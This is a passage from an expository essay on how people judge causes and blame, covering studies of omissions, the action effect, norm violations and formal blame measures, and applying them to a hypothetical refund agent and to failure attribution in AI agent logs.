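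Their second experiment is closer to that case. A machine breaks down because neither Janet nor Kate put oil in it, and oiling it is Janet's job. When Kate was the backup, 92% of participants said that her omission caused the breakdown, compared with 21% when nobody expected her to oil the machine. About 95% blamed Janet's omission whether or not Kate was the backup.

Survey respondents may say what they think researchers want to hear, so Henne and colleagues also used a memory test. They had 136 people read a longer version of the story, which said that Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down. When later asked to fill in the verb, 71% wrongly remembered "caused" if Kate was the backup, compared with 48% if she was not. The norm made a difference, but nearly half made the mistake even when Kate had no duty to oil the machine. That fits poorly with McGrath's view that an omission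 is not a cause at all unless it violates a norm.

Another of their experiments tested Beebee's claim. They asked some of 148 students whether Kate's omission caused the breakdown, and the others whether the machine broke down because of it. The average answers were almost the same (10.73 and 10.63 on a 14-point scale). If calling the omission a cause were a careless mistake, students who did well on a short test of reflective thinking should have been less willing to do it, but they weren't. The researchers grant that a failure to find a difference is weak evidence. The test also consists of trick arithmetic questions, and someone can be good at those and still confuse causation with explanation.

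### Why actions usually seem more causal

Norms influence these judgments, and so does the difference between action and inaction. When both have the same result, people tend to see the action as more of a cause, which psychologists call the action effect. In *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment*, Henne, Niemi and colleagues (2019) ran experiments to find out why.

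In one story, Ned's motorboat will start if the motor is in the lock position. Ned either finds it unlocked and locks it, or finds it locked and leaves it alone. Across three such stories and 806 participants, agreement that the result happened because of what the person did averaged 6.25 out of 7, compared with 5.75 for what the person did not do.

One explanation is that people think of causes as pushing their effects, and an inaction doesn't push anything. Another is that we find it easier to imagine someone not doing what they did than to imagine them doing something they didn't do. To separate these explanations, the researchers changed the stories so that the result was overdetermined. The boat would now also start if the gear was in neutral, and it was. If people were thinking about force, actions should still have come out ahead. Instead the ratings were 2.72 for actions and 4.11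 for inactions. A further experiment, with new stories and 1,695 participants, found the same reversal:

| Structure of the story | Action | Inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Both factors needed | 6.25 | 5.51 |
| Either factor enough | 3.26 | 4.50 |

Henne and colleagues explain the reversal with a theory by Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Joshua Knobe. In this theory, people who imagine an event not happening check whether it was necessary for the outcome, while people who imagine it happening in other circumstances check whether it was enough. If either of two factors would have been enough alone, neither was necessary. So when people imagine Ned not acting, they find that the boat starts anyway and give his action a low rating. They are less inclined to imagine away his inaction, so they pay more attention to the fact that it was enough.

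There is less support for the part of this explanation about what people imagine. A replication that asked participants directly which alternatives seemed relevant found no difference between actions and inactions. Ratings also don't always fall when an outcome is overdetermined. In one of the 2016 experiments by Henne and colleagues, two roommates each broke the rules by taking a dollar from a jar that held two, and a third roommate then couldn't buy milk. People rated each of the two as more of a cause when the third roommate needed both dollars, so that either theft was enough to stop her (about 6.1 out of 7), than when she needed only one, so that it took both thefts to stop her (5.1). The reversal is good evidence that force alone doesn't explain the action effect, but it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

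In run 1 the policy error and the skipped check were both needed, so the action effect should lead people to underrate the check. The shop's rule should have the opposite influence, and we can't tell from these experiments which would be stronger. The reviewer's wording might matter too, since she can write that the agent "opened the old policy" or that it "did not open the current one". In run 2, where either the policy or the order was enough to spoil the refund, the second wording might make the same step look more like a cause.

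### What would the missing act have been?

Stephan and colleagues studied how people imagine the act that did not happen, using animations of two balls. Ball B rolls either through a small gate or past it, while ball A stays still. Whether B went through the gate because A did not hit it depends on how A would have hit it, and there are countless possibilities. The researchers' computer model tries many starting times, directions and speeds for A and discards those that produce no collision. It then calculates the share of the remaining collisions that would have changed the result. The higher that share, the more strongly people should agree that A's inaction was a cause.

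A random collision is more likely to knock a ball away from a small gate than into it. The model therefore predicts that people will blame A's inaction more readily when B goes through than when B misses, and the 476 participants did. Some participants had first watched four clips in which a collision always sent B through the gate or always kept it out. Others were told that the balls belonged to two players, and that A's owner wanted to help or hinder the other. For both groups, the model includes only collisions close to the best one for the purpose, and both gave higher causal ratings than people with no such expectations. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.97, but there were only six averages.

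A second experiment used a wall with only two possible positions instead of ball A, so there was no doubt about what would have happened if the wall had moved. The 65 participants gave average ratings of 87.5 out of 100 when the ball went in because the wall stayed put, and 89 when the ball missed for the same reason.

Gerstenberg and Stephan (2021) extended this work with three experiments in *A counterfactual simulation model of causation by omission*. They suggest that norms affect judgments about omissions by changing which alternative people imagine. The more certain people are that this alternative would have changed the outcome, the more causal they judge the omission to be. If this is right, a duty helps with both difficulties, because it specifies who should have acted and roughly what they would have done.

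How much it helps depends on how precise the duty is. Suppose the shop's rule is only "check the refund before paying", and the agent in run 1 would have followed it by comparing the amount with the policy in the folder. That outdated policy had produced the wrong amount, so the two would have matched and the agent would have approved the payment. Skipping the check would then have broken the rule but made no difference, as in *Barnett*. If the agent would have used the current policy but overlooked the discrepancy one time in four, the model of Stephan and colleagues would give the omission a strength of 0.75. The refund model gives the omission full strength only because it assumes a perfect check.

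It is also harder to choose which alternative to imagine for an agent than for a ball. Gerstenberg (2024) observes in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* that we can imagine a person acting differently, having a different intention, or being replaced by someone else. Courts sometimes ask how a reasonable person would have behaved in the defendant's place. For the refund, a reviewer could imagine the same agent running the check, or a competent clerk doing the whole job. The clerk might have noticed the date on the policy at step 2, and then there would have been no error for the check to catch.

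A check may be missing because something stopped it, as when a software timeout cuts off a check the agent started at step 6. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (2025), studied a story with this structure. Mike knocks over a bottle, Jack reaches out to catch it, and Peter pushes Jack away. When Jack was a skilled juggler who could easily have caught it, people gave Mike's knock a causal rating of 0.69 and Peter's push 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Jack was slow and could barely reach the bottle, the ratings were 0.80 and 0.53. Jack never touched the bottle in either version, so people seem to have been considering what he would have done. In a second experiment with five new stories, the average difference was in the same direction, but the results varied a good deal between stories. By analogy, reviewers should blame the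 timeout more if the check normally works.

### Agents that give up

Omissions are common in the records of real agents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied agents on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer. Most failures were silent, meaning that the agent stopped early without an error and with a fluent, polite last message.

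Naagarajan and Streif call a failure a harmful action if some step made the goal unreachable, and an omission if the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach. In a harmful action, the step that made the goal unreachable is the "decisive step". This definition is stricter than Zhang and colleagues' decisive error, which only has to be a mistake whose correction would have led to success. To find the decisive step, Naagarajan and Streif take the database as it stood after each of the agent's steps and test whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. They call this replay, although the agent does not run again.

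Replay confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%. The share was 36% for the airline and 2% for the shop. For the rest, the researchers placed the label by convention at the point where the agent gave up, either the handoff to a human or its last use of a tool.

In one airline run, the agent reasoned about the request, looked up the customer's details, reasoned again and transferred the customer to a human. It never made the change to the reservation that the task required. The label marks the transfer as the step at fault, but the agent could have made the change at any time after looking up the details. The transfer differs from those earlier moments only because it came last. In some runs, the agent's first and only action was to transfer the customer, so no other action could be labeled.

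This convention makes the labels easy to guess without examining the run. In a separate set of 183 failures by two sizes of Llama 3.1, always naming the last step was right for 67% of the larger model's airline failures, 88% of the smaller model's airline failures and 96% of the smaller model's shop failures. Picking the step with the most unusual activity inside the model was right for 31%, 53% and 12% of the failures in those three groups, respectively.

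A language model that read the airline runs also did worse than the rule, scoring 41% on the smaller agent's runs and 5% on the larger agent's. When the researchers told it that the decisive step of an omission was the point of giving up, its scores rose to 85% and 31%. So much of its error, at least for the smaller agent, came from a disagreement about which step to assign an omission to. In the failures with a confirmed decisive step, that step tends to fall in the middle of the run, and the accuracy of always naming the last step drops to about chance.

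Naagarajan and Streif propose scoring every method by how much it improves on the best rule that ignores the content of the log. They try always naming the first, middle or last step, choose the most accurate of these rules on half of the runs, and subtract its accuracy on the other half from the accuracy of the method under test. Some methods keep an advantage after this correction. On the automatically generated runs in the Who&When benchmark, always naming the first step is right 16% of the time, while published methods range from 12.5% to 51.6%, so the best method must be using what is in the log.

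How often a failure is an omission depends heavily on the agent. The 596 failures came from the smaller Llama model, which is weak by current standards and succeeded in only 64 of its 660 runs. On the same airline tasks, 35% of failures in one set of Llama runs had a confirmed decisive step, compared with none for a Mistral model. For GPT-4.1, a stronger model from 2025, the share was 63% on shop tasks and 87% on telecom tasks in a newer version of the benchmark. Better agents may give up less and do more damage, although the tasks changed along with the agent.

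Even a step confirmed as decisive may not be the one at fault. Reading a policy, opening an order and skipping a check all leave the shop's database unchanged, so in each of the three refund runs the payment is the first step that makes the right result impossible, assuming the shop can't reverse it. Replay would identify the payment and miss the omission that allowed it.

### What the log would have to contain

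An omission has no log entry of its own, so reading the log more carefully won't reveal it. A polite handoff can even be correct, since some τ-bench tasks require no change to the database. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a language model to rate the 660 runs from 0 to 100 for signs of failure, it gave 640 the maximum score, including all 64 successful runs.

Before an omission can be a candidate, someone has to record what the agent was supposed to do and when. For the refund check, that record might look like this:

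| What to record | Refund check |
|---|---|
| Who has the duty | the refund agent |
| When it begins | when the agent has settled on an amount |
| When it is too late | when the agent sends the payment |
| What counts as doing it | comparing the amount with the current policy, and the order with the customer's message |
| What shows it was done | an entry giving the amount and the order that the agent checked |

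With this record, a simple program can search for a check that matches each payment. If there is none, it adds a line to the log just before the payment, stating that a check was due and did not happen. A reviewer can then test the omission like any other step. The entry for each check has to include the amount checked. In run 3, for example, the agent might have run the check after step 4 and then overwritten the figure at step 5. A search for any check would find that one, even though the shop never paid the figure that was checked.

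The start and the deadline matter because many omissions span several steps. In the airline run, the duty to change the reservation began once the agent had the customer's details and lasted until it handed the customer over. An accurate label would cover that whole stretch, which isn't possible in benchmarks that accept only one step number. Scoring omissions separately would be better than placing them all at the end.

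The record also shows what the missing act should have been, but not whether it would have worked. The reviewer needs to know the state of the system at the deadline, including the version of the policy that the check would have used. Without that information, she can't tell whether the skipped check would have caught the error or approved it.

A list of duties also leaves out safeguards that nobody has thought of. Suppose no rule at the shop tells the agent to check the date on a policy file. Unless agents usually check it, McGrath's account implies that the failure to check in run 1 did not cause the wrong refund, even though checking would have prevented it. That may be acceptable when the question is whom to blame. But a developer who wants to prevent the next failure should start from the longer list and look for absent acts that would have been easy and effective, whether or not anyone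 had a duty to perform them. If the shop then makes a rule about dates, the same omission will be a candidate cause the next time a refund goes wrong.

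## Which cause do people single out?

In run 1 the agent read an outdated policy (A) and skipped the required check (C). Correcting either mistake would have prevented the wrong refund, so both are causes under the but-for test, the NESS test and Halpern's definition. But if the customer asks what caused the wrong refund, the person answering will probably mention only one of them, which psychologists call causal selection.

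It is hard to guess which slip people would name. They tend to name unusual causes, which favors reading the outdated policy, since the agent does that on 40% of its runs but skips the check on 80%. But they also tend to name causes that break a rule, and only skipping the check did that. As in McGrath's account of omissions, "normality" covers both frequency (statistical normality) and conformity to rules (prescriptive normality).

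For a long time, most philosophers thought that people's choice of one cause over another was too haphazard to study. David Lewis wrote in 1973 that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination". As Woodward argues in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, experiments have since shown that these choices follow regular patterns.

### Rare events and broken rules

In the best-known experiment, from a 2008 paper, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser described a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them and professors are supposed to buy their own, but in practice both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Both contributed to the shortage, yet people tended to say that the professor caused it. In a later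 version, professors were allowed to take pens too, and people were less inclined to call the professor the cause. Professors took pens just as often in both versions, so the difference came from the rule.

A 2009 experiment by Roxborough and Cumby is closer to run 1, because the professors' usual behavior broke the rule. Assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors always took them although they were not allowed to. On the whole, people still said that the professor, not the assistant, caused the problem. This suggests that people would name the skipped check as the cause in run 1, even though the agent skips it so often.

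The person judging has to accept the rule. In a 2008 study of abortion and euthanasia, people with opposing moral views also disagreed about whether someone who performed the act had caused what followed. So two reviewers could read the same log and name different steps if one of them thinks the shop's rule about checks is pointless.

### When someone else breaks the rule

A broken rule also changes how people see the other causes. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) described a motion detector that goes off when two people are in a room. Suzy and Billy come in at the same time and set it off. People rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there, although Suzy did the same thing in both versions.

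Rare events have a similar effect. In another of their stories, Alex wins a game if a coin comes up heads and two dice total more than a certain number. The coin comes up heads and Alex rolls a 12. People were less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when the dice had to total more than 11, which happens once in 36 rolls, than when they only had to total more than 2.

*Causal superseding* rejects the explanation that people have a fixed amount of causation to share out, so that giving more to Billy leaves less for Suzy. It cites earlier experiments in which several causes were each necessary for an outcome and people held each of them fully responsible. The effect also disappears when one person is enough to set off the detector. People then rate Suzy the same whether or not Billy was supposed to be there.

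Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, used stories like these to ask about the person whose behavior varied. In one experiment Billy either broke a rule or kept to it, and in the other a cause was either unusual or usual. After excluding people who misunderstood the stories, they had 426 participants in the first and 370 in the second. These are the average ratings, from 1 to 7, for the event that varied:

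| Event | Both events needed | Either event enough |
|---|---|---|
| breaks a rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| keeps to the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| unusual | 5.58 | 3.89 |
| usual | 4.58 | 4.67 |

People judged Billy to be more of a cause for breaking a rule when the outcome needed both people, but less of a cause when either person was enough. If people judge the refund agent in the same way, a rule against using outdated policies would make A seem more important in run 1, where the failure depended on A. The same rule would make A seem less important in run 2, where the agent also opened the wrong order (B) and either mistake was enough to spoil the refund.

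### Which alternatives come to mind?

Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe proposed in 2009 that norms affect causal judgments by changing which alternatives people consider. To decide whether something was a cause, we imagine what would have happened otherwise, but we can't consider every way things might have gone. We mostly imagine replacing something abnormal with something normal. It is much more natural to think "if only the professor had bought his own pen" than to wish that the assistant had gone without one. We are therefore more likely to notice that the outcome depended on the professor than that it also depended on the assistant.

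Halpern and Hitchcock built this idea into the formal definition by ranking whole situations from more to less normal. In the strict form, an imagined situation can show that an event was a cause only if the situation is at least as normal as what actually happened. In the graded form, the better cause is the one whose imagined situation is more normal.

Their ranking doesn't have to use numbers, but in the refund model the chance of each combination of slips can stand in for normality. In run 1 the agent opened the right order, so the situations differ only in A and C:

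| Situation | Going by frequency | If the skip had a chance of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| what happened | 22.4% | 5.6% |
| A corrected | 33.6% | 8.4% |
| C corrected | 5.6% | 22.4% |

If we judge normality by frequency, a run with A corrected is more normal than what happened, and a run with C corrected is less normal. So A is the better cause, and under the strict form C is not a cause. The last column shows the result if the shop's rule makes skipping the check seem as abnormal as something that happens on one run in five. Both slips then count as causes, and C is the better one.

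The strict form gives a worse result in run 2. The chance of all three slips occurring together is 9.6%, and correcting only C, the skipped check, lowers it to 2.4%, so ranking by frequency again excludes C as a cause. With both A and B corrected, the chance is 33.6%, so those two remain a joint cause. But correcting C was the only single change that would have saved the refund. A ranking used to exclude causes altogether therefore can't be based on frequency alone.

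### A formula for causal strength

Ranking situations does not predict how strongly people will favor one cause over another. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, suggested that people imagine a few alternatives at random, and are more likely to imagine events that are frequent or that ought to happen. When we watch someone struggle with a puzzle, for example, we tend to think of the good moves they could have made, whether or not we expect them to make one.

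Icard and colleagues turned this into a formula. Each time people consider a candidate cause X, they imagine X either not happening or happening. If they imagine it not happening, they ask whether it was necessary, meaning that the outcome would have failed to occur in the actual circumstances. If they imagine it happening, they ask whether it was sufficient, meaning that the outcome would still have occurred if other circumstances had varied. Over many such checks, the share of "yes" answers approaches:

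strength of X = P(X doesn't happen) × necessity + P(X happens) × sufficiency

P is the chance that people imagine each possibility. Suppose X happened along with one other event, Y. If the outcome needed both, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is P(Y), so the strength is 1 − P(X) + P(X)P(Y). The strength rises as X becomes rarer and falls as Y becomes rarer. For Alex's coin, it is 0.99 when the dice had to total more than 2 and 0.51 when they had to total more than 11. If either event was enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is P(X). A rarer event is a weaker cause in this case, and the probability of Y makes no difference. The formula gives all the patterns described above, including the reversal.

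We first calculate the strengths in run 1 using the agent's own frequencies. Each slip was necessary. The outdated policy is sufficient whenever the agent skips the check, which happens with probability 0.8. Skipping the check is sufficient whenever the agent makes at least one of the other mistakes, which happens with probability 0.58.

- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92
- C: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.58 = 0.664

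So people who go by frequency should name the outdated policy. But suppose the rule makes them imagine the agent skipping the check with a chance of only 0.2:

- A: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68
- C: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.58 = 0.916

They should now name the skipped check. The figure of 0.2 is invented, since nobody has measured how much a rule like this changes what people imagine. The two slips are equally strong when the imagined chance of skipping is about 0.49, so the rule would have to lower that chance from 0.8 to below 0.49 for people to name the skipped check.

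### Correlation across imagined runs

Quillien and Lucas, in *Counterfactuals and the logic of causal selection*, propose instead that people imagine many ways the situation could have gone and notice how closely the candidate cause and the outcome go together across them. In simple cases, including the refund model, their measure of a cause's strength is its correlation with the outcome.

The imagined situations stay close to what actually happened. For each event, people copy what happened with probability s, and otherwise imagine the event happening with its ordinary probability. Quillien and Lucas found that s = 0.73 fit their data best. In run 1, people would therefore imagine the outdated policy with probability 0.73 + 0.27 × 0.4, or about 0.84. The probability is about 0.95 for the skipped check and about 0.08 for the wrong order, which did not happen.

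The two models give these strengths for the refund example, treating the rule in the same way as before:

| Run | Chance of skipping | Necessity–sufficiency: A, B, C | Correlation: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 (frequency) | 0.92, –, 0.66 | 0.81, –, 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.2 (rule) | 0.68, –, 0.92 | 0.56, –, 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.8 (frequency) | 0.32, 0.24, 0.66 | 0.24, 0.22, 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.2 (rule) | 0.08, 0.06, 0.92 | 0.13, 0.12, 0.93 |

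Both models predict that people will single out A in run 1 if they go by frequency and C if they go by the rule. In run 2, both predict that people will single out C in either case.

But the models differ in how the skipped check compares between the two runs. If we go by frequency, the necessity–sufficiency model gives it 0.66 in both runs, while the correlation model gives it 0.49 in run 1 and 0.79 in run 2. The correlation model's score is higher in run 2 because nearly every imagined version of that run contains at least one of the other mistakes, so the refund depends almost entirely on the check. An experimenter could test this by telling some people about run 1 and others about run 2, and asking both groups about the check.

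Neither model is meant for run 3, in which the agent replaced the policy's wrong figure with another wrong one. The outdated policy had no effect on that refund, so it should not be a candidate. Woodward cites an unpublished experiment on simulated collisions in which one event pre-empted another. People gave the highest ratings to the event that produced the outcome and rated the other event zero, however common each was.

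### Tests that separate the models

The necessity–sufficiency model and the correlation model agree about when people will favor the rarer of two causes, and most experiments use only two. Quillien and Lucas therefore used games with more causes. In one, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins with at least three colored balls. Two of the urns each have a 10% chance of giving a colored ball, and the other two each have a 90% chance. The player draws four colored balls, so no single draw was necessary to win. The necessity–sufficiency model predicts that people will favor the likely draws, and the correlation model predicts that they will favor the unlikely ones. The 37 participants rated the unlikely draws 6.45 out of 9 on average and the likely draws 5.35.

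Another game had three urns, with 5%, 50% and 95% chances of giving a colored ball, and the player needed two colored balls to win. When the player drew three, people rated the 50% urn highest. The correlation model explains this well, because in most imagined games the 95% urn gives a colored ball and the 5% urn doesn't, so the 50% urn decides the result. When the player drew colored balls from only the 5% and 50% urns, people rated the 5% urn highest (7.65, compared with 6.36 for the 50% urn). The rules and the chances were the same in both cases, so people must have considered what actually happened.

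The results of a third game favored the necessity–sufficiency model over the correlation model. Both models correctly ranked the draws within each version of the game, but only the necessity–sufficiency model also predicted how the draws compared across versions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the average ratings, compared with 0.80 for the correlation model.

Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022) found further support for the necessity–sufficiency model in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*. They used stories in which an outcome needed two events, and they varied whether each event violated a norm. The model predicts that a violation will raise an event's rating by more if the other event is also a violation. They confirmed this with 1,000 people who read about moral rules (for example, stealing a library book) and 3,000 who read about parts that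 were or weren't working properly. The result is more impressive because Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, who also worked on this study, had built the model to explain earlier findings, without this prediction in mind.

Gill and colleagues also point out that the correlation model doesn't usually predict this pattern. However, they tested an earlier version, in which people imagine events with their ordinary chances and don't stay close to what happened. To see whether that matters, suppose people imagine acceptable events with a chance of 0.8 and violations with a chance of 0.2. Each row below gives the rise in an event's rating or strength when it changes from acceptable to a violation:

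| | Other event is a violation | Other event is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, moral rules (7-point scale) | 2.75 | 2.30 |
| Observed, working parts (7-point scale) | 1.55 | 0.98 |
| Necessity–sufficiency model | 0.48 | 0.12 |
| Correlation model, ordinary chances | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Correlation model, s = 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

With s at 0.73, the correlation model also predicts the observed pattern, and still does if the chances are 0.9 and 0.1. So this experiment doesn't clearly favor either model. The necessity–sufficiency model also predicts the pattern for events that are merely rare, but Gill and colleagues did not find that pattern when they reanalyzed a large experiment in which people saw the chances as colored balls in urns. They suggest that people may treat such a task as a mathematical puzzle and stop thinking about causes as they ordinarily do. If so, a reviewer who reads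 percentages on a dashboard may judge differently from one who reads an account of what the agent did.

A model that predicts average judgments well may do much worse for individuals. In *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rehder, Zheng and colleagues taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another, then asked each student dozens of questions. The two best models used correlation to measure causal strength. Their predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with the average ratings of causes, but only 0.73 on average with each student's own ratings. Students also differed widely in how closely they stuck to what had actually happened. For about a fifth of them, the best model did not use the actual events at all. We should expect careful reviewers to disagree about run 1 even if they have the same facts and accept the same rules.

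### Is it really a judgment about causes?

So far we have assumed that norms affect how people think about causes. Knobe describes an opposing view that people's basic ability to judge causes is purely scientific, but other factors interfere with it. There are several proposals for what those factors might be.

Mark Alicke argues that people who disapprove of someone want to blame them, and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify it. One result in the experiment by Icard and colleagues fits this well. Breaking a rule raised Billy's rating less in the one story with a good outcome, perhaps because people don't like to give a wrongdoer credit.

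The reversal is much harder for Alicke to explain. When either person's action was enough, people rated Billy as less of a cause if he broke the rule, but a desire to blame him should have raised their ratings. People also rate a wire as more of a cause of a buzzing sound if it should not have touched the battery, though they presumably don't blame the wire.

Still, blame may have an additional effect. In the experiments by Gill and colleagues, moral violations raised causal ratings about twice as much as malfunctions did. The comparison is imperfect because participants rated whether a person "caused" the outcome in the moral stories, but whether the outcome happened "because of" a part in the malfunction stories.

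**Accountability.** Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann suggest that people interpret the causal question differently from how researchers intend it. If a story explains at length who may take pens, and readers are then asked whether the professor "caused" the problem, they may reasonably think the question is who should answer for it. Justin Sytsma and colleagues go further and argue that the ordinary meaning of "cause" includes responsibility. On either view, people are answering a question about accountability, which also depends on what the person knew and intended, so their answers aren't mistaken.

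This is plausible for the pen story, and it would explain why people name the rule-breaker even when rule-breaking is common. Like Alicke's account, it has difficulty explaining the reversal, unless people also hold a rule-breaker less accountable when someone else's permitted act was enough to produce the outcome. Gill and colleagues propose a similar test for their own result, in which people are asked directly about blame and accountability to see whether those ratings follow the same pattern.

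**Conversation.** People may name the skipped check only because it is worth mentioning, while believing that the outdated policy was just as much a cause, as on Lewis's view of omissions. By itself this doesn't predict the reversal either, but there is some evidence that people choose causes with a listener in mind. In *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, Droop, Quillien and Bramley asked 284 people to explain outcomes when they could see only some of the causes. For example, a chef passes a cookery test by finishing a main course or a dessert that the judge likes. People could see which dishes the chef had finished but had to infer which ones the judge had liked.

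They chose one of the hidden causes 61% of the time. A model that combined reasoning about the hidden causes with the correlation model did not predict such a strong preference. Droop and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to pass on something the listener would otherwise have to work out. If reviewers do the same, they may favor the skipped check for a reason unrelated to the rule. The outdated policy appears in the log, but the reviewer has to infer that the check is missing.

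The reversal is good evidence that norms affect how people think about causes, as well as how they assign blame. But none of these experiments rules out the other influences, and in the pen story and run 1, those influences all push people toward naming the rule-breaker. A reviewer can avoid much of the problem by following Wright and Puppe's advice to argue about causes and responsibility separately.

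### What is singling out a cause good for?

Woodward argues that people make many kinds of causal judgment, and that those that single out one cause serve particular goals. One possible goal is to identify the best place to intervene. The cause people name would then be the one to change to prevent or produce the outcome. He adds that people don't always make the judgments that would serve this goal.

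In Run 1, the cause people single out may not be the best one to fix. When normality is judged by frequency, both models select the outdated policy. But if the shop keeps the policy up to date, 24% of runs will still end in a wrong refund, whereas if it makes the check compulsory, none will. Judging by frequency leads to the wrong repair because people look for what was unusual about this run, and skipping the check wasn't unusual.

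The problem gets worse as the bad habit becomes more common. If the agent skipped the check on every run, the necessity–sufficiency model would give the skip a strength of 0.58 and the outdated policy the maximum of 1. People might not think of the skip as a cause. Woodward cites evidence that people don't judge a factor to be a cause when it is always present, as oxygen is when a match starts a fire. A rule that requires the check can make them notice the skip, but only if they know the rule and take it seriously. A developer who wants to fix the agent should therefore compare how many failures each repair would prevent, rather than rely on which step stands out in one run.

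## When is a cause of the failure not to blame for it?

Suppose the outdated policy in run 1 had no date and was in the folder where the shop keeps its current policies. The agent had no reason to doubt it, and a careful clerk would have used it too. Reading it (A) was still a cause of the wrong refund, but most people would hesitate to say the agent was at fault at step 2.

A step can also be plainly wrong and make no difference. For *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark the errors in 50 failed runs by AI agents. They marked 381 errors and counted one in each run as critical. Of the other 331, agents later repaired 61.9%, and another 6.6% went unrepaired but affected nothing. In one case, an agent counted four search results as two, but no later decision used the number. The remaining 31.4% lasted until the end of the run, so some of them may also have contributed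 to the failure.

### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, first published in 2004, propose a way to measure blame that takes account of what the actor believed. We list the situations that the actor considered possible just before acting, with a probability for each. In each situation we work out the action's degree of responsibility for the outcome (which is 1 if the outcome depends on the action, and less if other things would have to change first). The degree of blame is the average:

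degree of blame = sum of (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in it)

"Responsibility and Blame: A Structural-Model Approach" gives the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

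By step 6 the refund agent has chosen a policy and an order, but it doesn't know whether it made a mistake with either. Going by its usual record, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.58. If it made any, the wrong refund depends on the skipped check (C), so skipping the check has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it made none, the refund is right and the degree is 0. The degree of blame for skipping the check is therefore 0.58.

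Now suppose that at step 2 the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that the policy page is outdated:

| Situation | Probability | Responsibility of using the page |
|---|---|---|
| page is current | 0.95 | 0 |
| page is outdated, agent runs the check | 0.01 | 0 |
| page is outdated, right order, no check | 0.028 | 1 |
| page is outdated, wrong order, no check | 0.012 | 1/2 |

The degree of blame is 0.028 + 0.006, or about 0.03. In run 1, the policy error and the skipped check both have a degree of responsibility of 1, but the skipped check has about 17 times as much blame.

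That comparison is a little unfair, because the two figures are based on different beliefs. An agent that thought the page only 5% likely to be outdated would put the chance of an earlier mistake at about 0.34 at step 6, so its blame for skipping the check would also be about 0.34. If it had also been certain at step 2 that it would run the check later, its blame for using the page would be zero, so this measure assigns less blame to an overconfident agent.

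### Whose beliefs should count?

Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, the degree of blame relative to the doctor's own beliefs is 0. But a lawyer might argue that the danger is well known and that the doctor should have measured the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high relative to what the doctor would then have believed. Blame could also be judged relative to what the doctor believed after the death. Different legal theories have used each of these three sets of beliefs, and the definition of degree of blame doesn't specify which to use.

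The choice makes a large difference to step 2:

| Beliefs used | Degree of blame for using the page |
|---|---|
| the agent's own guess, 5% outdated | 0.03 |
| how often the agent's policies are outdated, 40% | 0.27 |
| what a look at the date would have shown, 100% | 0.68 |
| everything the reviewer of run 1 knows | 1 |

For most reviews, the best choice is probably what the agent should have believed, given the evidence it had or could easily have obtained. This is also the most practical, since a log records which files the agent opened more reliably than what the agent believed. If the page had a date on it, the reviewer would use the third row. If not, she could use the second, provided the shop had told the agent how often its policies were out of date.

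Chockler and Halpern point out that their definition leaves out intentions and the other actions available. Those other actions matter here because the agent had to use some policy to do its job. A blame of 0.27 for using the page is a criticism only if the agent could have done something better, such as asking a colleague. Skipping the check is easier to criticize because running it was an obvious alternative.

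### How much does the outcome matter?

If we calculate the agent's blame from its beliefs before it acted, the outcome makes no difference, although people don't usually judge this way. Skipping the check has a degree of blame of 0.58 even on a run where the agent made no other mistake and the customer received the right amount.

Cushman (2008) found that judgments of how wrong an action was depended mainly on what the person believed and wanted. Judgments of blame and punishment also depended on whether the person had caused harm. In one story from the study, described in the review *Moral judgment as information processing*, Jenny welds a piece of metal in a sculpture class. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner, whether she thinks the welding will do so, and whether her partner gets burned. The burn had almost no effect on how wrong people thought Jenny's action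 was, but it did affect how much they blamed her.

The outcome matters less than the intention, though. In an experiment in *Wrongness and Blame Judgments and Their Dynamics*, the average judgment was 3.27 when the outcome was harmful and 2.49 when it was neutral, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Whether the act was intentional made about three times as much difference. The researchers had predicted that intention would affect judgments of wrongness more than judgments of blame, but in an earlier stage of the same experiment the two effects were almost equal (2.98 and 2.91 points), and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

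Knowing the outcome can also change what people think the actor should have expected, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged in advance said a flood was too unlikely to justify the precautions. Among those who judged after a flood, a majority said the city had been negligent in not taking precautions.

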